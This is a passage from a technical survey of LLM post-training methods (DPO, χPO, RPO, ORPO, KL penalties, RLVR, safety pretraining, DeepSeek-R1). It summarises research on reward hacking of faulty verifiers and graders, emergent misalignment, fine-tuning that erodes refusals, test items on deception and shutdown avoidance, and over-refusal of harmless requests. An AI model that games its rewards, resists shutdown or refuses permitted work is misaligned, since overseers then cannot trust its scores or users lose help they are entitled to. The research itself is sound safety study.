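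DPO and χPO differ most clearly when the data miss an important answer. Suppose the reference model gives half of its probability to a safe answer worth 0.5, and 1 in 2,000 to each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0. All other answers are worth 0. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 pairs will contain neither rare answer, and so provide no evidence about which is better. If training then swaps their values, at β = 0.05 DPO's optimum gives the worthless rare answer a probability of about 96%, while χPO's optimum gives it about 0.5% and still favors the safe answer.

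Raising β would also protect DPO, but it would stop the model from learning much from the data it does have. Huang and colleagues prove that no value of β works well for DPO in examples like this, and that χPO can compete with any model whose answers the data cover well.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the preference data comes from the reference model, and that the language model can represent the optimum. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The paper also proves that no algorithm can have the same guarantee for more general preferences.

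The experiments are small but use three random seeds. A one-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

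At the standard setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the two methods tied. χPO was much better when training ran too long or β was too small. Part of this advantage comes from comparing them at the same β, where χPO's stronger penalty kept the model closer to the reference model. For a developer who tunes β and stops training on time, the benefit may be small.

A limit of 1 + R/β is also very tight for whole answers. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, no answer could become more than about 21 times as likely. This limit may suit a model that already answers well, but it is far too strict for a base model, so a chi-squared penalty would be a poor fit for single-stage training.

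Both theoretical objections show that a KL penalty can be too weak, but not that a developer can safely remove it without replacing it.

### An SFT term as a substitute anchor

The best theoretical argument for merging SFT with preference training is that the SFT term can itself guard against errors in the reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive such a term by asking which model would do best against a pessimistic reward:

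$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

L(r) is the usual loss for fitting a reward to preference pairs, and η sets the degree of pessimism. The baseline, marked "base", is a set of answers that the data cover, such as the chosen ones.

For each candidate model, the inner minimisation finds the reward that makes it look worst compared with the baseline, while still roughly fitting the data. Lowering the reward for answers outside the data doesn't worsen the fit, so a model that depends on such answers does badly. A model is safer if it gives answers like the chosen ones, because the data limit how far the reward for those answers can fall.

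To turn this into a practical loss, they swap the order of the maximum and minimum. For a fixed reward, the best model is the familiar KL optimum π\*, and its reward minus the penalty comes to β log Z(x). The term in η then becomes the average of β log Z(x) − r over the baseline answers. By the formula used to derive DPO, this equals −β log π\* plus a constant. Minimising it means raising the probability of the baseline answers, which is SFT. With the chosen answers as the baseline, the result is

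$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The name RPO stands for regularized preference optimization.

The guarantee requires only partial coverage, meaning that the preference data must cover the baseline answers and those of the model RPO is supposed to match, but not every bad answer. The bound on the gap between RPO and that model then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N preference pairs, so four times as much data halves it. If the data contain no good answers to a prompt, the theorem guarantees little.

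Swapping the maximum and minimum is the weak point because it requires the possible rewards to satisfy a convexity condition, which neural networks generally don't meet. Huang and colleagues build a counterexample much like the one with two rare answers. Its only two possible rewards fit the data equally well and give the same SFT loss, so the SFT term doesn't distinguish between them. This worst case shows that the guarantee can fail, but not that the SFT term is useless in practice.

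### Does the proof cover ORPO?

Liu, Lu and colleagues mention ORPO as a method with similar components, but their proof doesn't apply to it. The proof uses the KL penalty to find π\* and uses the reference model to convert a reward into DPO's loss. ORPO's preference term uses the odds of length-normalised probabilities, and no choice of reference model turns it into DPO's loss.

The proof comes closer to covering CPO, whose loss is RPO's with a uniform reference, and could formally apply if the other conditions held. But the bound includes the KL divergence between the target model and the reference, divided by √N, where N is the number of pairs. Against a uniform reference, this divergence could be around 1,000 for a 100-token answer, which would add about four points of reward to the bound with 60,000 pairs. A divergence of 45 from an SFT reference would add less than 0.2.

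The theorem and ORPO also weight the SFT term differently. In the theorem, the term's gradient shrinks relative to DPO's as the dataset grows, whereas in ORPO at λ = 0.1 it supplies most of the gradient regardless of dataset size. The theorem therefore supports adding a little SFT to DPO more directly than it supports replacing DPO's anchor.

An SFT term also preserves the model's ability to give the example answers well, but it does less than a KL penalty to discourage occasional bizarre ones. Suppose a model starts writing gibberish 10% of the time and otherwise keeps its answers in their old proportions. Its average SFT loss rises by only 0.11, however strange the gibberish is. If the reference model gave gibberish a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence on the model's own answers would be 1.06, and it would be higher for rarer gibberish.

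RPO's measured gains over DPO were modest. It raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.2% to 23.3% on Mistral 7B and from 15.4% to 15.5% on Gemma 7B. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons on held-out prompts, but each test had only 150 examples, so either result could be chance. RPO had a clearer effect on displacement, keeping the chosen answers notably more likely than DPO did.

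These tests of KL penalties and SFT terms all started from models that had already gone through SFT, and none compared reward hacking in single-stage and staged training. It is reasonable to expect ORPO's SFT term to limit over-optimisation, but these experiments don't show whether it does so as well as a separate SFT stage followed by DPO.

### Why training with verifiable rewards dropped the penalty

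In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or running tests on code. Many developers dropped the KL penalty from this kind of training in 2025. DAPO, a well-known example from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway.

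Removing the penalty is also consistent with the argument for having it, because a correct number is correct however unusual the reasoning behind it. It avoids both running a reference model on every new answer and the stalls that led other teams to keep resetting their reference models. The rewards are also usually capped, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

A capped reward can still be wrong. A program may pass because it detects the tests, and a wrong answer may happen to match the expected format. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that at the KL optimum, answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. The penalty therefore can't raise the odds of correct answers relative to wrong ones that pass the check.

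Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the check, and 60% are wrong and fail. With a reward of 1 for passing and a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal model gives 48% correct answers and 16% wrong answers that pass. At β = 0.25, the figures are 73% and 24%. Weakening the penalty increases both hacking and correct answers, and the ratio of correct answers to hacks stays at three to one. With no penalty, a model that always hacks earns the same reward as one that is always correct, so the reward doesn't determine which one training produces.

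Without the KL penalty, the starting point matters more. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this in a simplified setting with no language model. When hacked answers started at a 10% share, training on the faulty reward improved correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded training. This gives developers another reason to keep an SFT checkpoint and inspect it for hacks before reinforcement learning.

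Real training also differs from the ideal optimum because all prompts share the same weights. In *Wrong the Same Way*, hacking increased as the verifier's errors became more universal, at every learning rate at which training converged. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. A shortcut that works on one prompt can therefore spread to others, and a KL penalty that in theory treats each prompt separately may not account for this.

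Better checking is the more direct remedy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact reward with seven versions that each have one deliberate fault. One overly generous version reduced the true reward in every replication run, and the reduction was statistically significant in most of them. A second overly generous version did even more damage.

Most of what people ask a model to do has no exact reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in which a language model grades medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models checked the criteria on which the answers had newly gained credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the undeserved share of this new credit rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't eliminate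 it.

These results compare rewards and graders, not penalties, so they don't measure how much hacking a KL term would have prevented. They do suggest that the case for dropping it is much weaker when a model does the grading. The reward is then a learned judgement again, with errors that training can exploit. A developer who has removed the KL penalty needs another way to notice when the score stops reflecting the quality of the answers.

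## Does safety behaviour survive better with one stage or several?

Most preference data and nearly all mathematics rewards involve few or no harmful requests, so even when the reward is accurate, a model can score well while losing safety behaviour it learned earlier. That behaviour consists of refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones (including those that only sound alarming, such as how to kill weeds), and behaving as well when carrying out tasks with tools as in chat.

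A good score on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval can't replace these measures, because they test which answers a judge prefers.

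### How later training erodes refusals

A model can lose its refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this on models that are now old. Qi, Zeng and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both safety-trained, and fine-tuned them for one epoch on ordinary instruction data. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

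| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Qi and colleagues suggest two causes, ordinary forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a dataset in which the assistant always does what the user asks also teaches it to comply with harmful requests.

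Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data only partly restored safety. Adding 250 to Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 still left it at 22.1%, four times the rate before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues think this is because the original safety training used RLHF, while the refusal examples were trained with only SFT.

In a standard alignment pipeline, a later stage can also weaken the safety behaviour learned in an earlier one. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and ran SFT on 100,000 examples, including some refusals. They then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which mostly reward helpfulness. In their baseline, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points across three sets of harmful prompts, with drops ranging from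 11.7 points on AdvBench to 51.9 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also reduced refusals. Lu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt) to teach the model to find greatest common divisors. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, although the reward had nothing to do with safety.

Both runs kept the SFT checkpoint as a reference model, but neither used it to constrain the model on the harmful prompts, which is the gap Fernando and colleagues pointed out. Keeping a reference model is therefore not enough to preserve safety from one stage to the next.

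### Why safety training is often shallow

Refusals may be easy to lose because safety training changes so little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. Over the text of harmful answers, each chat model's token probabilities differed from its base model's mainly at the first few tokens.

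The first few tokens of an answer are enough to make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the base model start with phrases like these cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to make these openings more likely.

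Neither SFT nor preference training puts much pressure on a model to change its behaviour beyond the first few tokens of an answer, and merging the stages doesn't change this. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens, and training cuts the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.0005. The whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely even if the other 199 probabilities stay the same. DPO's loss depends only on the probability of whole answers, so this lowers it as much as the same reduction spread over all 200 tokens would. People don't write SFT examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. On-policy training doesn't fix this either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to practise recovering from.

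Shallow changes are also quick to undo. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

They therefore tested a fine-tuning loss that protects those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\Big(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big)$$

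Here π_aligned is a frozen copy of the safe model, and β_t sets the strength of the anchor at position t. At each token, the gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the safe model. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 at β_t = 2 but 0.89 at β_t = 0.1. The team set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening could hardly change while the rest of the answer could adapt.

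The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless datasets, starting from 1.5% harmful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

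The constraint barely reduced performance on summaries and queries. On mathematics, it removed about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning and improved safety slightly. Gemma barely lost any safety on these datasets even with ordinary SFT, so there was little loss to prevent.

This is a much more targeted use of a reference model than DPO's, whose anchor applies only to whole answers.

Developers can also deepen safety training by teaching a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. Before this training, the model completed 42% to 57% of answers that had begun harmfully, depending on the length of the opening. Afterwards it completed 3% to 5%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

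Newer work suggests that safety training is often shallow but doesn't have to be. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models with DPO in a staged curriculum and measured how much the training reduced the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, this suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO. In this case, the deeper safety training came from adding a curriculum to preference training rather than from merging it with SFT.

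*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still recognise harm internally far into a harmful reply. The signal is weak in the tokens the model is writing, but becomes clear when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So the model still has the information it needs to stop, but the effect of that information on its behaviour seems to be shallow.

### What comparisons of the losses show

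Few studies directly compare the loss functions on safety, and those that do are small. None of the studies below tests joint SFT and DPO training or compares ORPO from a base model with SFT followed by DPO, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

The best evidence on single-stage training comes from *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026). It reports training three base models with plain SFT, with SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and with ORPO. The WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT datasets contain harmful requests, many of them disguised. The XSTest dataset contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

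| Base model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
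| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers in every case, and it refused fewer harmless requests than plain SFT. That is a good result for a single-stage method, but the two methods were trained on different data. The SFT runs used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary instructions. ORPO needs preference pairs, so the team gave it 11,179 examples from a safety dataset, apparently without the ordinary instructions. Some of its advantage may come from training on more safety data.

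The models trained with ORPO may also have become less capable. On a sample of 200 MMLU questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT. The Gemma model scored roughly eight points lower after ORPO than after SFT. A less capable model may be less able to give a harmful answer, so lost ability could explain part of the apparent safety.

ORPO looks much worse in Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained copies of one SFT checkpoint of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on instruction and safety data with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO. The PPO and DPO models were the safest. The ORPO model was the least safe, and its safety fell sharply on prompts from datasets it had not trained on. A language model judged the responses, but it agreed with human raters on 98.4% of safety judgements.

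The two results don't contradict each other, because Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT, while Janiak and colleagues compared it with DPO. Janiak and colleagues also started ORPO from an SFT model, the set-up in which it did poorly on chat quality too. ORPO may well be safer than plain SFT and less safe than two-stage training, but no single experiment here includes both comparisons.

The evidence on SimPO is even more indirect. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration. With Llama 3 3B, PPO largely preserved the stances learned in SFT, while DPO strongly amplified the preferred stance when the SFT model already favoured it. SimPO changed the stances less than DPO did, although it has no reference model. So removing the reference model doesn't always increase drift, but a change of stance on immigration is quite different from a loss of refusal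 behaviour.

One clear advantage of separate stages is that the second can correct the first. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), SFT taught a model how to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, but the model also refused 40.5% of harmless ones. DPO then taught it to refuse more selectively, which cut that rate to 11.0% while the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test.

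*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that, in several families of models, safety came mostly from instruction tuning, which also made the models refuse more harmless prompts. When the team tried to build preference pairs from a fine-tuned model's answers, most harmful prompts yielded none because the model never complied with them. Harmless prompts did yield pairs, in which a helpful answer was preferred to a needless refusal.

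Such pairs target the mistakes that SFT has just introduced. A developer who trains in one run from a base model can't collect them in advance, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse too much. The developer could use pairs from another model, but those would reflect that model's mistakes.

A preference stage can also make over-refusal worse. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) ran DPO on safety pairs in which every preferred answer was a refusal. The refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed fairly stable in most models, but it rose above 20% in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with nearly 4,000 pairs. That model was also the safest one tested. When both answers in a pair are refusals, likelihood displacement can instead make a model refuse less, so the content of the pairs may matter as much as the number of stages.

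### A KL penalty as a defence against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and it can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves broadly. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may start giving dangerous advice on everyday questions.

A reference model seems well suited to preventing this, since the developer wants the model to learn one task and otherwise stay the same. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a penalty to the SFT loss, equal to λ times the KL divergence from the original, safe model, with λ = 0.1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four fields, then asked it general questions. They compared the penalty with mixing in good data equal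 to 5% of the training set. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the general questions.

| Narrow training data | No defence | KL penalty | Good data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misbehaviour in each field. It also kept the share of incoherent answers to the general questions to about 2% or less, compared with 11% to 23% without a defence.

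However, the KL penalty discourages every change, good or bad. To measure this, Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with swapped symbols, models trained with ordinary SFT scored 30% to 38%, while those trained with the KL penalty scored 0% or 1%. The reference model assigns high probability to answers based on the usual meanings, so the penalty is large on the very tokens that have to change.

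The penalty did less harm to performance on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model scored 44.6%, slightly above the 41.6% from ordinary SFT. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a three-billion-parameter model rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one. So the harm seems to depend on how strongly the new task contradicts the reference model's predictions.

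The good data avoided this drawback. The team picked examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals because these had led to incoherent answers. A model trained with these examples learned the swapped symbols about as well as with ordinary SFT, but 11% to 15% of its general answers were incoherent, more than under the KL penalty. Most of the scores come from single runs, so small differences between the two defences mean little.

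Here, merging objectives by mixing the right examples into the run protected the model about as well as penalizing it for drifting from a reference model, and it restricted learning less. The penalty's protection is also fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite other work in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

A developer can also apply the KL penalty only to a set of safety prompts, as *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does, so the model is free to change on the new task. The paper argues that matching all of the safe model's token probabilities teaches more than imitating a refusal, because the probabilities also contain information about which other tokens are unsafe. In principle, restricting the penalty this way would avoid the problem with swapped symbols, since prompts that use them would carry no penalty.

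### When safety training comes last

Safety training in the final stage, such as DeepSeek-R1's safety rewards, can't be eroded by later training, but it may not remove misbehaviour learned earlier. In a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning led to broader misbehaviour. Later chat-style safety training left misbehaviour in agent tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training.

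The likely explanation is again coverage. A safety stage made of conversations doesn't train the model on what to do with a code editor or files. Some of the good behaviour may carry over, but the training doesn't ensure this.

The order of the stages also affects which problems a developer's tests can detect. If the safety stage comes last and uses chat prompts, safety tests that also use chat prompts measure only the setting that stage was sure to improve. A model could pass them and still misbehave as an agent. Developers could find such a gap more easily by also testing the model before the safety stage and on agent tasks.

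Ordinary models show a similar gap without any reward hacking. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) gave chat models requests that look harmless but would lead them to misuse their connected tools. On the strictest measure, no model refused more than 25% of these requests, although many had received extensive safety training. Average refusal rates were about four times the strict ones, which suggests that the models were inconsistent rather than always willing. After DPO on 4,410 pairs made for this problem, the best model still refused only a third of the requests on the strict measure.

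Adding agent examples to a late stage therefore helps, but may not be enough. Neither study shows that a merged run would do better. The Anthropic result does suggest that developers shouldn't rely on the last stage to repair misbehaviour that an earlier stage rewards. Preventing the reward hacks, or including safety examples while the model is learning to act as an agent, would address the problem during that earlier stage.

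### Putting alignment into pretraining

The most complete form of merging puts alignment data into pretraining, so the model never goes through a long stage without alignment. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) was an early test of this on models with around 100 million parameters. It conditioned the training text on preference scores, so the model could learn from bad text without treating it as an example to imitate. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach led to less toxic output than fine-tuning did.

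Maini and colleagues took the idea much further with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored 600 billion tokens of web text for safety and filtered them. They had another model rewrite many harmful passages as explanations rather than deleting them, such as a parent telling a child about the history behind a disturbing photograph. They also added refusal dialogues, moral lessons and a tag that marks unsafe text. Attacks succeeded against the resulting model 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures.

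Timing affected how well safety behaviour lasted. Maini and colleagues report that when a model learned the tag only during fine-tuning, the association was brittle and failed after further training on harmless data. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data sources fixed and introduced safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With standard decoding, starting at 20% to 60% often produced the most robust model, and the benefit was clearest after later fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at 0% worked better when the developer also steered the model towards safe text during generation.

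Teaching safety in pretraining can make a model refuse harmless requests, just as teaching it in SFT can. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and wouldn't help design an advertisement for diapers. The paper's own method adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. It cut the success rate of one kind of attack on base models from 9.9% to between 1% and 3%, before any fine-tuning.

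Tice and colleagues studied misaligned goals rather than harmful requests. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied what the text said about AI. Their test has 4,174 questions on subjects such as deception and avoiding shutdown, and each question offers an aligned and a misaligned course of action. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action on questions whose scenarios appeared in the added documents, and on questions with no matching documents.

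| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted through SFT and DPO. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model pretrained on stories of aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, nearly as low as the 13.2% from adding them throughout.

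These striking results come from models choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent. Each model was trained only once. The added documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by two to four points and did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

Lu and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether safety survives later training. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model and finished pretraining each on a different set of 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One copy was trained on harmful scenarios with critiques and revisions, and the others on material such as web text or mathematics. All six then went through the same SFT, which trained them to refuse, and scored within about one point of each other on safety and capability.

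The two models differed once training continued. After DPO, the baseline's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points, while that of the copy trained on safety text fell by 24.0. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic, the drops were 16.9 and 6.1 points. A developer who tested only the SFT checkpoints could not have told the models apart. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that SFT scores did not predict the results of reinforcement learning.

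Order mattered within pretraining too. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate then fell during DPO.

| Test prompts | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 | 50.7 |

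Moving alignment into pretraining doesn't make it permanent, because later pretraining can remove it too. The protection also shrank as safety text became a smaller share of the total. The same 500 million tokens of safety text gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, but only about 0.5 after four trillion. If protection depends on that share, a model trained on four trillion tokens would need between 4 and 40 billion tokens of safety text.

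The protected model also refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The protected model had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish which requests to refuse.

None of this work removes the need for post-training. Lu and colleagues' models learned their refusals from SFT, and the safety text only made those refusals last longer. Tice and colleagues' base model trained with aligned documents did better on their test than the ordinary model did after SFT and DPO. Post-training made the aligned-document model slightly worse in some settings, perhaps because the post-training safety data dealt with misuse rather than deception. But the test only required choosing between two options, and a base model trained on many stories about well-behaved AI still has to learn to hold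 a conversation.

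## Do the same trade-offs appear when reinforcement learning stages are merged?

Developers of reasoning models face similar choices. Their SFT examples are mostly worked solutions from a stronger model, and their reinforcement learning may cover mathematics, code, tool use and human preferences. They can skip SFT, combine it with reinforcement learning in one loss, or train on several rewards at once.

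### R1-Zero and R1

The best-known attempt to skip SFT is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team trained a base model with 671 billion parameters using only reinforcement learning, with GRPO as the algorithm. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. DeepSeek left out SFT because it suspected that human solutions would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could find.

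The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which the reward didn't cover.

R1-Zero dropped the SFT stage but kept a reference model. Its loss included a very weak KL penalty, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. As with other moving references, the penalty didn't constrain the final model to stay close to the base model.

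R1 brought SFT back, in a pipeline with four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language, produced Dev2.
3. A second round of SFT, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, produced Dev3. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out, this round started again from the base model, so the earlier stages influenced Dev3 only through its training examples.
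4. A last round of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness together, produced R1.

The table shows the model's results across these stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
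| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The full pipeline made R1 much better than R1-Zero as an assistant and at programming. R1's lead on the AIME is about half a problem out of 30, and R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA and CNMO.

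Dev1 had never had any reinforcement learning, so its low mathematics scores aren't due to forgetting. Dev2 is a fairer comparison with R1-Zero because both had trained on reasoning rewards. Dev2 scored lower on all three of the first tests, which fits DeepSeek's suspicion about SFT. But Dev2 also trained with the language reward, which slightly lowered performance in a separate test, so SFT may not be the only cause.

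R1's last stage was itself merged, combining rewards for reasoning, general quality and language consistency into a sum. The model's AlpacaEval score rose by over 25 points with no loss in mathematics. Keeping reasoning questions in the training data probably helped. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

R1-Zero also depended on a strong base model. DeepSeek says the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen correct solutions that the base model occasionally produced. A model that almost never produces correct solutions gets almost no reward to learn from.

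### Switching between SFT and reinforcement learning

Hybrid post-training (HPT) deals with this problem one question at a time. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, have the model answer each question eight times and call the share of correct answers P. The loss is

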